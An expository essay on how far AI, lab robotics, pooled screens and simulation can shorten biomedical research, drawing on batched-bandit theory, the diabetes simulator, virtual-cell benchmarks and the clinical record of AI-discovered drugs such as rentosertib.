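To find genes whose loss makes a cancer cell resistant to a drug, for example, biologists order a mixture of short genetic guides, each of which directs the CRISPR editing system to disable one gene. Four guides for each of 20,000 genes makes 80,000 guides. Viruses carry the guides into the cells, at a dose low enough that most cells receive one guide or none. With 500 cells per guide, the experiment needs 40 million cells, which fit in a few flasks. The biologists treat some of the cells with the drug, wait two or three weeks, and sequence the guides in the survivors. If the guides for a gene have become much more common than in the untreated cells, losing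 that gene probably protects against the drug.

Pooling lets researchers run 20,000 experiments in the time of one, but they wait just as long for results because the cells still divide once a day. Newer versions measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, so they can show how a change affects a cell as well as whether the cell survives. Pooling also works in animals. Researchers can inject one mouse with a hundred kinds of drug-delivery particle, each kind carrying its own DNA label, and then sequence the labels in the liver, lungs and spleen to see where each kind went.

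Pooling fails when the experiments interfere with each other. If a changed cell releases a signal that affects its neighbours, the effect is wrongly attributed to the neighbours' own changes. Pooling also can't measure traits of the whole animal, such as lifespan, blood pressure or memory, separately for each treatment. A mouse can carry a hundred labelled particles, but it has only one lifespan, so testing a hundred anti-ageing drugs takes a hundred groups of mice.

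### How many rounds a search needs

Robots and pooling make each round of experiments bigger. Whether that shortens a project depends on how many rounds must be run one after another. There is some mathematical work on this question.

In a "multi-armed bandit" problem (the name comes from slot machines), someone has a fixed list of options and a budget of T tests. Each test gives a noisy result. The aim is to keep the "regret" low, which is the total amount lost by testing worse options instead of using the best one throughout. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, asked what happens if the tests have to come in M batches, with no learning inside a batch. Clinical trials are one of their examples. With K options, the best achievable worst-case regret grows roughly as

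√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

With one batch the exponent is 1. As M rises it falls quickly towards ½, which is what a learner could achieve by looking at every result before choosing the next test. For a million tests, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the penalty for working in batches is:

| Batches | Worst-case regret compared with one test at a time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 10 times |
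| 3 | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 1.25 times |

Almost all the benefit of using earlier results to choose later tests comes from the first four or five rounds. The number of rounds needed generally grows as log log T, where T is the number of tests, so a thousand times more tests would add about one round. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) had already found this growth rate for two options.

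The method is to test every option equally, drop the ones that are clearly worse, and test the rest in a much larger batch. With four rounds and a million tests, the rounds would end after about 1,600, 63,000, 400,000 and 1,000,000 tests. Gao and colleagues proved that choosing the batch sizes along the way, instead of fixing them in advance, makes essentially no difference.

The number of rounds needed depends somewhat on the goal. When the best option is better than the rest by a clear margin, a fully sequential learner does far better than the worst case, and matching it in batches takes up to about log T rounds, or 14 for a million tests. But a drug company mostly wants to find the best molecule and doesn't mind testing poor ones along the way. For that goal, *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (2023) gives a method that needs three batches on average and, when the required certainty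 is very high, uses as few tests as possible. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches* (2021) extends the log log T result to the kind of model that self-driving laboratories use, where testing one recipe also gives information about similar ones.

Running experiments in parallel helps anyone who has a large laboratory and a fixed list of candidates to test. If each round takes a month, the search takes less than half a year.

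Other searches don't parallelise like this. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) studies the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, possibly with sharp creases, in n dimensions. Until roughly n^(1/3) rounds have passed, taking many measurements per round (up to any fixed power of n) gives no faster progress than taking one. That is about ten rounds with a thousand dimensions and about a hundred with a million. The two results are compatible because the number of tests needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A laboratory can test everywhere in a space with few dimensions and then narrow down, but in a space with many it has to decide where to look next from what it has just found.

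Open-ended research has a further difficulty, because nobody has the list. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 could at first use only the ingredients on the shelf. Its notes kept proposing others, so people bought the ones they could find and added them for later rounds, and several ended up in the best recipes. It also suggested enzymes that mostly weren't for sale. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls today's best autonomous laboratories "fenced-in explorers", since they can only consider hypotheses that they have the equipment to test. He builds such systems himself, and doubts that the molecules society most needs lie inside the fence. (Even inside it, a result can be hard to interpret, as happened at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials.)

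Suppose a problem takes six steps of invention, where the results of each step suggest the options for the next, and each step needs four rounds of testing. Those 24 rounds would take two years if each lasted a month, or 24 years if each lasted a year. Six is only an illustration, and no theorem gives the real number. A better reasoner might skip some steps by working out from existing knowledge what others would have to discover. GPT-5 did a little of this when it proposed several key ingredients of the record recipe before anyone had shown it the paper.

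### Discoveries that depend on other discoveries

Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in a decade relies on most major discoveries being independent of one another. He thinks hundreds are waiting to be made, but acknowledges that some depend on others.

His own examples include CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, light-controlled neurons and CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms a patient's immune cells. A team working on CAR-T in 2005 didn't have to wait for the team working on light-controlled neurons, but nearly all of these advances depended on DNA sequencing, and most depended on ways to carry genes into cells. McCarty argues that this kind of dependence is usual, and that new tools come from a deeper understanding of how cells work.

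The history of CRISPR shows how long such a chain can be. Frederick Sanger published his sequencing method in 1977. In 1987, researchers sequencing a gene in *E. coli* found odd repeats next to it. In 2005, several groups noticed that the DNA between such repeats matched viruses, and in 2007 an experiment with yogurt bacteria showed that the system protects them from infection. Biochemists turned it into a programmable DNA cutter in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023.

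That's 46 years, but very little of the first 35 was spent waiting for cells, because the experiments of 2007 and 2012 used bacteria and purified molecules, which are fast. Most of the delay came from the 18 years before anyone matched the repeats to viruses. This supports Amodei, since a tireless reader of DNA databases might have found the match sooner, though not in 1987, when the databases held hardly any of the matching virus sequences. The last step took 11 years, much of it spent getting the editor safely into patients' cells and testing it in people.

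A series of discoveries that build on one another can therefore be quick if each step is quick. This dependence delays research most when each step is slow, such as studying mice as they age or running a human trial. Amodei's claim seems right for the discoveries within reach at any one time, but weaker for a whole century of them, because much of what biologists would discover in the 2080s depends on what they would learn in the 2050s.

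Parallel projects can also fail together. DeBardeleben warns that every project in a programme may look plausible while all rest on the same mistaken assumption. If ten independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten depend on a single idea that is 10% likely to be true, the chance that any succeeds is at most 10%. He recommends reserving some laboratory capacity for experiments that could prove the shared assumption wrong.

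### Two days for the hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, debate and rank hypotheses. Its best-known result concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of mobile DNA that spread antibiotic-resistance genes between species of bacteria. Biologists wanted to know how the same piece gets into such different species. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs attach to the tails of many different viruses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that this matched the main finding of an independent laboratory study that had not yet completed peer review. The Imperial College London team behind that study had worked on the problem for over a decade, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*.

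Co-Scientist's two days can't fairly be compared with the team's ten years, because the team had to find out which question to ask and then show that the answer was true, while Co-Scientist was given the question and some background. Its answer was immediately convincing only because the team had already done the experiments. Without them, biologists would have had a ranked list of hypotheses and would still have needed to grow the bacteria. But the result suggests that the team could have had the right idea much earlier, and so might have spent less laboratory time on wrong ones.

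In a second case, where the answer was not known in advance, Co-Scientist proposed drug targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Researchers tested drugs against these targets in organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in a dish. Some of the drugs, including the cancer drug vorinostat, reduced the scarring, but drugs aimed at pathways with more support in the literature did not. The AI saved at least one round of experiments by choosing better targets, though it was still choosing from a list. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that Co-Scientist and a similar system, FutureHouse's Robin, mostly tested straightforward hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that". Testing such hypotheses is close to the bandit setting, where a few rounds are enough.

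Google has since linked Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of layered materials, and that the product had some of the right structure. Such a link can shorten the time between an idea and its test in chemistry, where a reaction may take hours.

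The next steps for vorinostat are slower. Gary Peltz, who led the liver work, told PsyPost that his team was still using organoids to test whether it can reduce scarring that has already formed, which most patients would have. He was also talking to drug companies about developing the drug further.

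## Replacing experiments with simulation

Robots and pooled screens let a laboratory do more in each round of experiments, but scientists still have to wait for the round to finish. A good simulation can replace the round entirely. If a simulator could replace three of every four rounds in the earlier example of a 24-round invention, six real rounds would remain. The work would take six months instead of two years if each round took a month, or six years instead of 24 if each took a year.

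Aircraft makers have used simulation in place of some experiments for decades. Biologists can do the same for a few problems, but not yet for most of the ones that slow medicine down.

### What a simulation needs

To replace an experiment, a simulation first needs a way to predict effects from causes. Sometimes scientists know the rules. For example, air flowing over a wing obeys equations that physicists wrote down in the 19th century. When the rules are unknown or too complicated to use, a model can learn the pattern from data, but it needs many examples.

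A simulation also has to be small enough to run on available computers. A simulation of airflow divides space into small boxes and time into short steps. To capture details half the size, it needs twice as many boxes in each of three directions and twice as many time steps, which makes 16 times the computation. Details a tenth of the size take 10,000 times as much. In *Testimony of Michael Garrett* (2006), Boeing's director of airplane performance told the US Senate that his engineers could compute the airflow over a wing but were probably decades away from computing an aircraft's noise. Simulating noise requires small boxes because sound has short wavelengths, and the simulation would also have to include the landing gear, the flaps and a running engine.

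Finally, somebody has to validate the simulation against real measurements in the range where people will use it. A model that matches every test at cruising speed may still be wrong about an aircraft that is about to stall. This condition causes the most trouble because people most want simulations where measurements are difficult, and so they have the least data there to check them against.

### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

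In 1980 Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels before it settled the design of the 767. For the 787, 25 years later, it tested 11. Garrett said that those 11 also took fewer people and less time to design, and that the tunnel results matched the computed ones. He hoped later aircraft would need only two or three.

Testing fell by less than the number of wings tested. Boeing (2004) planned more than 15,000 hours of wind-tunnel time for the 787, and slides from Boeing (2009) give a 50% reduction in the tunnel testing used to shape the aircraft. Simulation can rule out poor designs, but engineers still have to measure the good ones at many speeds, angles and flap settings.

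Aircraft engineers rely on wind tunnels most where simulations are weakest. OLCF, a US government supercomputing centre, describes how Boeing's simulations of takeoff and landing could produce more than one answer to the same problem. Engineers also use wind tunnels to test unusual shapes, such as a NASA and Boeing model with much longer, thinner wings. Airflow is a favourable case for replacing experiments with simulation. When NASA studied whether simulation could replace physical test facilities over 10 to 20 years, it narrowed the study to airflow, partly because computing was several years further ahead there than in some other aerospace fields.

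Fewer wing tests also didn't bring the 787 to market sooner. The 767 entered service about four years after its launch in 1978, while the 787 took about seven and a half years from its launch in 2004. Boeing got a better wing for less effort, but trouble with suppliers and with building a mostly composite airframe caused much of the delay, and the flight tests took another 20 months. Garrett told the senators that Boeing would never eliminate wind-tunnel and flight tests.

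### The diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. In an artificial pancreas, a sensor measures blood sugar every few minutes, an algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. A bad algorithm could kill someone by giving too much insulin and driving their blood sugar too low, so developers expected to test each algorithm in animals before trying it on people.

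Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulated patient instead. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe how it works. The model keeps track of glucose in the blood and in the tissues, which respond more slowly. For the blood, the main equation is:

change in glucose = supply from food + supply from the liver − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss through the kidneys − net flow into the tissues

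Insulin lowers the liver's supply of glucose and raises the amount the tissues use, after a delay while it spreads from under the skin. Each virtual patient is a set of values for the constants in the equations, such as how strongly the tissues respond to insulin. The software draws these values at random from distributions meant to match real people. The first version had 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) reports that it also imitated the errors of real sensors and the behaviour of real pumps.

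The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials on 18 January 2008. Slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers, give 17 April as the date the agency allowed a human trial based entirely on simulation. The University of Virginia estimated that this cut development from several years to six months.

This problem suits simulation unusually well. Physiologists had studied glucose and insulin for decades, the equations are easy to compute, and blood sugar is easy to measure and reacts within hours.

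Even so, the first version was weak at low blood sugar, the range that matters most for safety, and improving it took experiments on people. Insulin works more strongly once blood sugar falls below a certain level, and the 2008 equations left this out. Physiologists had learned of the effect by giving patients insulin and controlling their blood sugar with a drip. Dalla Man and colleagues added it to the 2013 version and checked it against 32 patients whose blood sugar had fallen to 50 milligrams per decilitre under supervision. They also lowered the virtual patients' average resting level from 140 to 120, because human trials of the artificial pancreas had used a target of about 120.

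Human trials still took place. In December 2019, almost 12 years after accepting the simulator, the FDA cleared Control-IQ, a pump system whose algorithm grew out of the Virginia group's work. The clearance followed a six-month trial in 168 patients.

### Proteins and genes

Physicists understand the forces between atoms, but simulating every atom while a protein folds takes far too much computation, so AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from data. The 2020 version learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had already measured, and from the sequences of related proteins. For many ordinary proteins, biologists can now use its prediction instead of measuring the structure. AlphaFold 3 (2024) extended the method to proteins attached to DNA or to small drug-like molecules.

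A structure shows where a drug molecule sits on a protein, but chemists also need to know how tightly it binds. Boltz-2, which MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, predicts this about a thousand times faster than detailed physics simulations and, on some tests, almost as well. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced a system that was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at placing drug molecules in a set of hard cases unlike its training data. These tools let chemists skip making many of the molecules that wouldn't have bound. They still have to find out whether blocking the protein helps a patient, which depends on how the whole body responds.

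Google DeepMind has also moved from proteins to the DNA that controls them. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe a model that takes a million letters of DNA and a description of a type of cell, then predicts how active the genes in that DNA will be and what happens if one letter changes. At a setting where 90% of its picks are correct, it finds twice as many of the DNA variants known to affect gene activity as earlier models did. It can also estimate some measurements that nobody has made in a given type of cell, because it has learned from related measurements in other types.

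### Whole cells

Nobody has a set of equations for a whole human cell, so a "virtual cell" model has to be trained on data too. Researchers perturb a cell by turning a gene up or down, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. The model's usual task is to predict those changes.

A reliable simulator would be valuable here because there are too many experiments to run. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs. At 1,000 cells per pair, testing them all in a single type of cell would take 200 billion cells. Even an enormous screen of a billion cells would cover only half a percent of the pairs.

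So far the models have performed poorly. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately crude rules. One test used data on 100 genes turned up one at a time and 124 pairs turned up together. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of the other pairs. One crude rule simply added the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and another triples it, this rule predicts that both together will raise it sixfold. Every model made substantially larger errors than this rule.

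The additive rule can't predict when two genes together will have an effect that their separate effects don't suggest. But the models were no better at finding these cases than a rule that always predicts no change.

In another test, the models had to predict the effects of single-gene perturbations missing from their training data, and none consistently beat the average of the training results. A simple linear model beat everything else after Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained it on perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Training on millions of unperturbed cells helped only a little. At least in these tests, the right kind of measurement mattered more than a sophisticated model. The tests used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines.

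Researchers still disagree about how general the failure is. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that the large models do better on the measures used in several newer comparisons, and concludes that the question is still open. In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models and three simple baselines on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs. The complex models didn't consistently beat the simple baselines at predicting broad trends.

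They also found that a model can score high and still predict poorly. In cells from new donors, each model's predicted changes had a correlation above 0.9 with the real ones, yet the predicted and real lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped by only about 35%. For new drugs, two of the methods got the direction of the change right about 81% of the time but predicted changes less than a third of the real size. Biologists need an accurate list to choose which gene to study next and an accurate size to choose a dose. More data didn't always help. Adding one dataset improved the predictions on all six measures, but adding another from the same study made all six worse.

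The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a yearly contest to measure progress. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams tried to predict what happens when researchers turn down particular genes in human stem cells. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models got much better at distinguishing the effects of turning down different genes and at identifying which genes were affected, but still didn't consistently beat naive baselines. The winning team combined deep learning with ordinary statistics because its purely AI-based versions hadn't reliably beaten the statistics alone.

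The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict the effects in six cell lines without seeing any perturbed cells from them. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that many important cells are rare, won't grow outside the body, or change once they leave their tissue. A simulator would help most with those cells, but its predictions about them would be hard to check.

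The sequencing company Illumina won Arc's virtual cell competition and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of cell measurements (Illumina, 2026). All the top seven teams used real experiments to find their answers, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The rules allowed teams to bring their own data, so the ranking may partly reflect who had the most relevant measurements.

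Funders have reached a similar conclusion. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced a $1.8 billion commitment, with partners including the US Department of Energy and Google DeepMind, to produce biological data for training such models. Researchers have yet to collect most of the data that virtual cells need, whereas AlphaFold could be trained on decades of measured protein structures.

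### Organ chips and the retreat from animal testing

An organ chip is a small piece of plastic with channels that researchers line with living human cells. Fluid flows past the cells as blood would. Like a computer simulation, the chip is meant to stand in for an animal.

The best-known test of the idea comes from Emulate, a company that sells the chips. In 2022 its researchers used 870 liver chips to test 27 drugs with known effects on the human liver. The chips flagged 87% of the drugs that had harmed patients and none of the others. That's impressive because the harmful drugs had got past animal tests, but 27 drugs is a small sample and Emulate had a stake in the result. A liver chip also can't reveal damage to memory or fertility, or a tumour that takes years to appear. Because the cells are alive, researchers still have to wait days or weeks for an answer.

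Regulators have started to allow such methods. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests of new drugs in 2022. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years, and to use computer models, human cells and organ chips instead. The agency started with monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins designed to attach to one target. Animal tests often predict the effects of these drugs in people poorly, because an antibody made for a human protein may not attach to the animal's version. In December 2025 the FDA proposed letting makers of many such antibodies shorten or drop the usual six-month safety studies in monkeys.

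This will spare many animals, but it won't save much of a drug's development time. In the 16-year timeline for a typical drug, testing in cells and animals takes about one year. Removing that year would speed up the project by a factor of 1.07. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* reports a larger effect. In a survey of 80 people in the industry, the investment bank TD Cowen found that AI cuts the time and cost of work before human trials by as much as 70%. If a 70% time saving applied to all 5.5 years of laboratory work, the project would take about 12 years, a speed-up by a factor of 1.3.

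Replacing animals could matter more if the new methods predicted drugs' effects in people better than animal tests do, because fewer drugs would then fail in trials. Axios reports that some investors worry the models still leave out how people's bodies respond and how much people differ, in which case about 90% of new drugs would keep failing.

### Simulated patients

The diabetes simulator shows that a simulated patient can be good enough to replace a test, but few diseases provide as much data as quickly as diabetes does. A sensor that reads blood sugar every five minutes produces more than 100,000 measurements per patient per year, and each dose of insulin shows its effect within hours. A cancer trial that measures survival gets one number per patient, sometimes after several years. A simulator of cancer survival would have to learn from far fewer outcomes and also describe the tumour,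 the immune system and how they change each other.

Where engineers understand the mechanism, simulated patients can add to a trial without replacing it. For example, researchers have combined real and simulated patients to estimate how often the wire connecting a heart device to the heart will break. Companies also use statistical "digital twins", which forecast how a patient would have done without the drug, so that they can use smaller control groups. Those forecasts come from records of earlier patients and don't predict what a new drug will do.

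### Whether a better AI could build better simulators

Optimists reply that the failures of virtual cells built by today's researchers are a poor guide to what a much more capable AI could do. Amodei expects AI to develop cell and animal models, "or even simulations", that predict human results more accurately and so reduce the number of trials that must be run in sequence. His evidence is AlphaFold, which did far better than decades of careful physics modelling by human experts. Few of those experts expected this.

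The usual objection, which DeBardeleben makes, is that reasoning can't supply a missing measurement. That is true, but AlphaGenome 2 shows that a model can sometimes estimate one from neighbouring measurements. An AI might also find overlooked data or invent instruments that collect new data faster. The objection is strongest when the missing data concern something new or slow. For example, there can be no data on the ten-year effects of a new kind of drug until people have taken it for ten years. Amodei admits in a footnote that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, people might not know it by then.

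DeBardeleben adds that better simulations make measurements more valuable. A validated simulation can reject many candidates before they reach a laboratory, but researchers need real data to know where they can trust it. The more questions they use simulations to answer, the more measurements they need to check the results.

The other common objection is chaos, which Amodei counts among his own limits. A small error in the starting measurements grows like this:

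error after time t = starting error × e^(λt)

Here λ (lambda) is a constant that sets how fast the error grows. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only ten days of useful forecast, and measuring it a million times more accurately adds 20.

Chaos may prevent an AI from predicting when one person's cancer will return, but still allow it to predict how many cancers in a thousand will. Clinical trials measure averages of this kind, such as how many patients in each group survive. Averages can be predictable even in a chaotic system. Nobody can predict where each swirl of air behind a wing will go, but Boeing can compute the lift because it depends on the average of all the swirls. Missing data therefore look like a more serious limit than chaos. Money and better instruments can help fill the gaps, though researchers often have to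 wait for patients to live and age before they can collect the data.

### Which tests simulation replaces

| Test | Effect of simulation so far |
|---|---|
| Animal tests of insulin-control algorithms | Replaced them |
| Measuring the structure of an ordinary protein | Often replaces it |
| Wind-tunnel tests of wing designs | Cut the number of designs from 77 to 11 |
| Making and testing drug-like molecules | Makes it rarer |
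| Animal safety studies | Starting to make them rarer, with help from human cells and organ chips |
| Perturbing genes in cells | Helps choose experiments, but rarely replaces them |
| Flight tests and human trials of new drugs | Leaves them in place |

The middle rows could move up the table as models improve, and the time saved depends heavily on the models' accuracy. Suppose the team working on the invention that needs 24 rounds simulates three rounds before each real one, and each simulated round gives the right answer 90% of the time. All three are then right 73% of the time. When they aren't, the real round exposes the mistake and the team repeats all four rounds. On average the project needs about eight real rounds, a third of the original number. If each simulated round is right only 60% of the time, all three are right just 22% of the time and the project needs about 28 real rounds,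 so the team would finish sooner by doing all 24 rounds as real experiments.

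## Choosing better drugs to test

About 14 of every 15 drugs that companies put into human trials never reach the market. Simulations can't replace those trials yet, but AI could help by choosing better drugs to test, so that companies run fewer trials on drugs that don't work.

### What fewer failures would save

The number of candidates that have to enter human trials for each approved drug is:

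candidates per approval = 1 / (Phase I pass rate × Phase II pass rate × Phase III pass rate × approval rate)

The recent success rates of 47%, 28%, 55% and 92% multiply to 6.7%, which means about 15 candidates for each approved drug. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) puts the chance of getting from Phase I to approval higher, at 9 to 14%, which means 7 to 11 candidates. Doubling the success rate from 10% to 20% would halve the number of candidates tested per approval from ten to five, but it wouldn't shorten any individual trial.

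Choosing better drugs could greatly increase approvals, but only if the industry can run more Phase III trials. Of 100 candidates that enter Phase I today, 47 go on to Phase II, 13 to Phase III and about 7 to the market. If AI picked only drugs that would succeed, all 100 would reach the market, about 15 times as many. But companies would then need to run 100 Phase III programmes instead of 13, and Phase III trials are the largest and most expensive kind. If companies could still afford only 13, approvals would only about double.

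Fewer failures can also shorten the wait for a treatment when each attempt depends on the results of the last. At a 28% pass rate, it takes 3.6 attempts on average to get a drug through Phase II. Phases I and II together take about six years, so trying one idea at a time would take around 21 years, even if every drug passed Phase I. At a 56% pass rate, it would take about 11 years. For most of the common diseases, several teams work at once, so the time saved would usually be smaller.

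### Predictive validity

Companies use results from cells, animals and computer models to choose which molecules to test in people. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues define the predictive validity of such a model as the correlation, across many candidates, between the model's score and how useful the drug turns out to be for patients. A model with a correlation of 1 ranks the candidates perfectly, and one with a correlation of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

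An earlier paper, *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), used this idea to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, after adjusting for inflation, even though the tools of drug research improved enormously. Jack Scannell had already named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards because Moore's law describes computer chips getting ever cheaper. The 2016 paper argues that a small fall in predictive validity can cancel out a huge increase in the number of compounds screened.

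A simple version of the calculation shows how. Suppose the true quality of compounds follows a bell curve, a laboratory model gives each compound a score, and the company picks the one with the top score. Then:

expected quality of the pick = predictive validity × expected top score

Both quality and score are in standard deviations above the average compound. The top score rises very slowly as the company screens more compounds, from about 3.2 for 1,000 compounds to 4.4 for 100,000. The quality of the pick comes out like this:

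| Compounds screened | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.4 helps about as much as screening 100 times as many compounds. So an AI that can propose a million molecules adds little if it ranks them using a poor model of the disease. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that feeding AI data from poor biological models produces more wrong answers per second.

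Scannell and Bosley also suggest why validity might have fallen over time. A good model of a disease tends to lead to good treatments, and scientists and companies then move on to the remaining diseases, which have poor models. This hypothesis is hard to test because a company can't measure its model's validity until many of the drugs it chose with that model have succeeded or failed in people. Even an excellent model, such as the rat used for osteoporosis, doesn't make the trials faster.

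### Why Phase II matters most

In August 2026 the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Scannell, published a review of AI in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They described the evidence that AI had affected clinical results as "disappointingly limited". They also modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at every stage of development. Shaywitz (2026), who co-wrote the review, reports in *AI in Drug R&D* that better clinical success helped most, especially around Phase II. An OECD chapter by Szalay gives an earlier version of the calculation, based on Bender's previous work. This version models a 20% cut in either the failure rate or the cost of each phase, whichever saves more.

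The pass rates above, combined with some round, invented costs, reproduce the pattern. If each candidate costs $30 million in the laboratory, $15 million in Phase I, $40 million in Phase II and $150 million in Phase III, one approved drug costs about $1.25 billion, including the failures.

| 20% improvement | Saving per approved drug |
|---|---|
| Cheaper Phase III trials | 5% |
| Cheaper laboratory work | 7% |
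| Fewer Phase I failures | 10% |
| Fewer Phase III failures | 14% |
| Fewer Phase II failures | 26% |

Improving the pass rate in Phase II helps most because most candidates fail there. Cutting the 72% failure rate by a fifth would raise the pass rate from 28% to 42%, so a company would need 10 candidates per approval instead of 15. Even if laboratory work were free, the company would save only 36%.

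Most AI work nevertheless goes into the early steps, such as finding molecules that bind to a target. Shaywitz thinks this is because those steps have plentiful data and give quick answers. Public databases hold more than a million molecules with known biological activity, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Besides binding to its target, a drug has to reach the right tissue, avoid harming the patient and change the course of the disease.

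In their review, Bender and colleagues also warn against judging AI by general accuracy scores. Two models can have nearly the same score, yet one may be better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones. They would rather judge a model by whether it changes a real decision, such as which programme a company stops.

Daphne Koller, a pioneer of machine learning, thinks the main weakness is the choice of target. In Shaywitz's account, she says drug designers are getting good at making keys, but often "for the wrong locks". Her company, insitro, uses AI to understand the causes of disease, so she has a commercial interest in this view. She accepts that some drugs fail in Phase II for other reasons, such as too little of the drug reaching the diseased tissue or a badly designed trial. But a better-shaped molecule can't make up for a target that doesn't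 matter to the disease, and strong evidence that a target drives a disease substantially improves a drug's chances.

### The record of AI-derived drugs

The first widely quoted success rates came from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* It found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I, far above the usual rate, but only about 40% had passed Phase II, which it called comparable to historical averages. Pearlman (2026) argues in *The Power of the Gatekeeper* that this is because success in Phase I depends mostly on the molecule's properties, while Phase II tests whether the idea behind the drug is right.

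The Phase II figure was always uncertain, because so few drugs had reached that phase. If four drugs out of ten pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The comparison also depends on the baseline, since 40% would be a clear improvement on the recent industry rate of 28%. Roland's newer figures for small companies show the same pattern, with a clear advantage in Phase I and none in Phase II.

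Newer counts are larger but vary. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services, reports that a 2026 analysis linked to the American Society of Clinical Oncology found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies, with 60 through Phase I and eight through Phase II. Another publisher counted more than 173 programmes in clinical development. No drug that is AI-designed in the strict sense has yet passed Phase III. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) contrasts this with the more than $40 billion that venture capitalists have invested in the field this decade.

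Several early leaders have disappointed. Recursion once aimed to find 100 clinical-stage candidates in its first ten years. Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* found that it had four after roughly a decade. In May 2025 the company shelved three drugs to cut costs after a merger, as Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reported. A drug for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics, which had used AI to identify it, failed to get beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

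None of this settles whether AI improves the pass rate in Phase II. Researchers would need about 115 finished Phase II programmes to distinguish a true pass rate of 40% from one of 28% by the usual statistical standards. They would need about 22 to detect a doubling to 56%.

The drugs with results so far also come from older methods, since chemists designed most of them years before today's models existed. A molecule designed in late 2026 that spends the typical time in preclinical testing, Phase I and Phase II will have its Phase II result in about 2033. The results so far are therefore weak evidence for or against current AI.

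### Rentosertib

The best single test so far is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. The Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule, so rentosertib tests both uses of AI.

Insilico went from choosing the target to Phase I in under 30 months, according to Francis. That work typically takes about five and a half years. The drug entered Phase II in the US and China in 2023, and Insilico announced the first results in November 2024.

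The Phase IIa trial had 71 patients, divided among a placebo and three dosing schedules. After 12 weeks, doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity, so an increase is encouraging. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

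Insilico announced the start of Phase III on 7 July 2026, and IntuitionLabs gives 9 September as the date of the first dose. The trial is to have 320 patients. In Insilico's announcement of the first dose, the lead investigator expected approval in three to four years if things go well, or about 2030.

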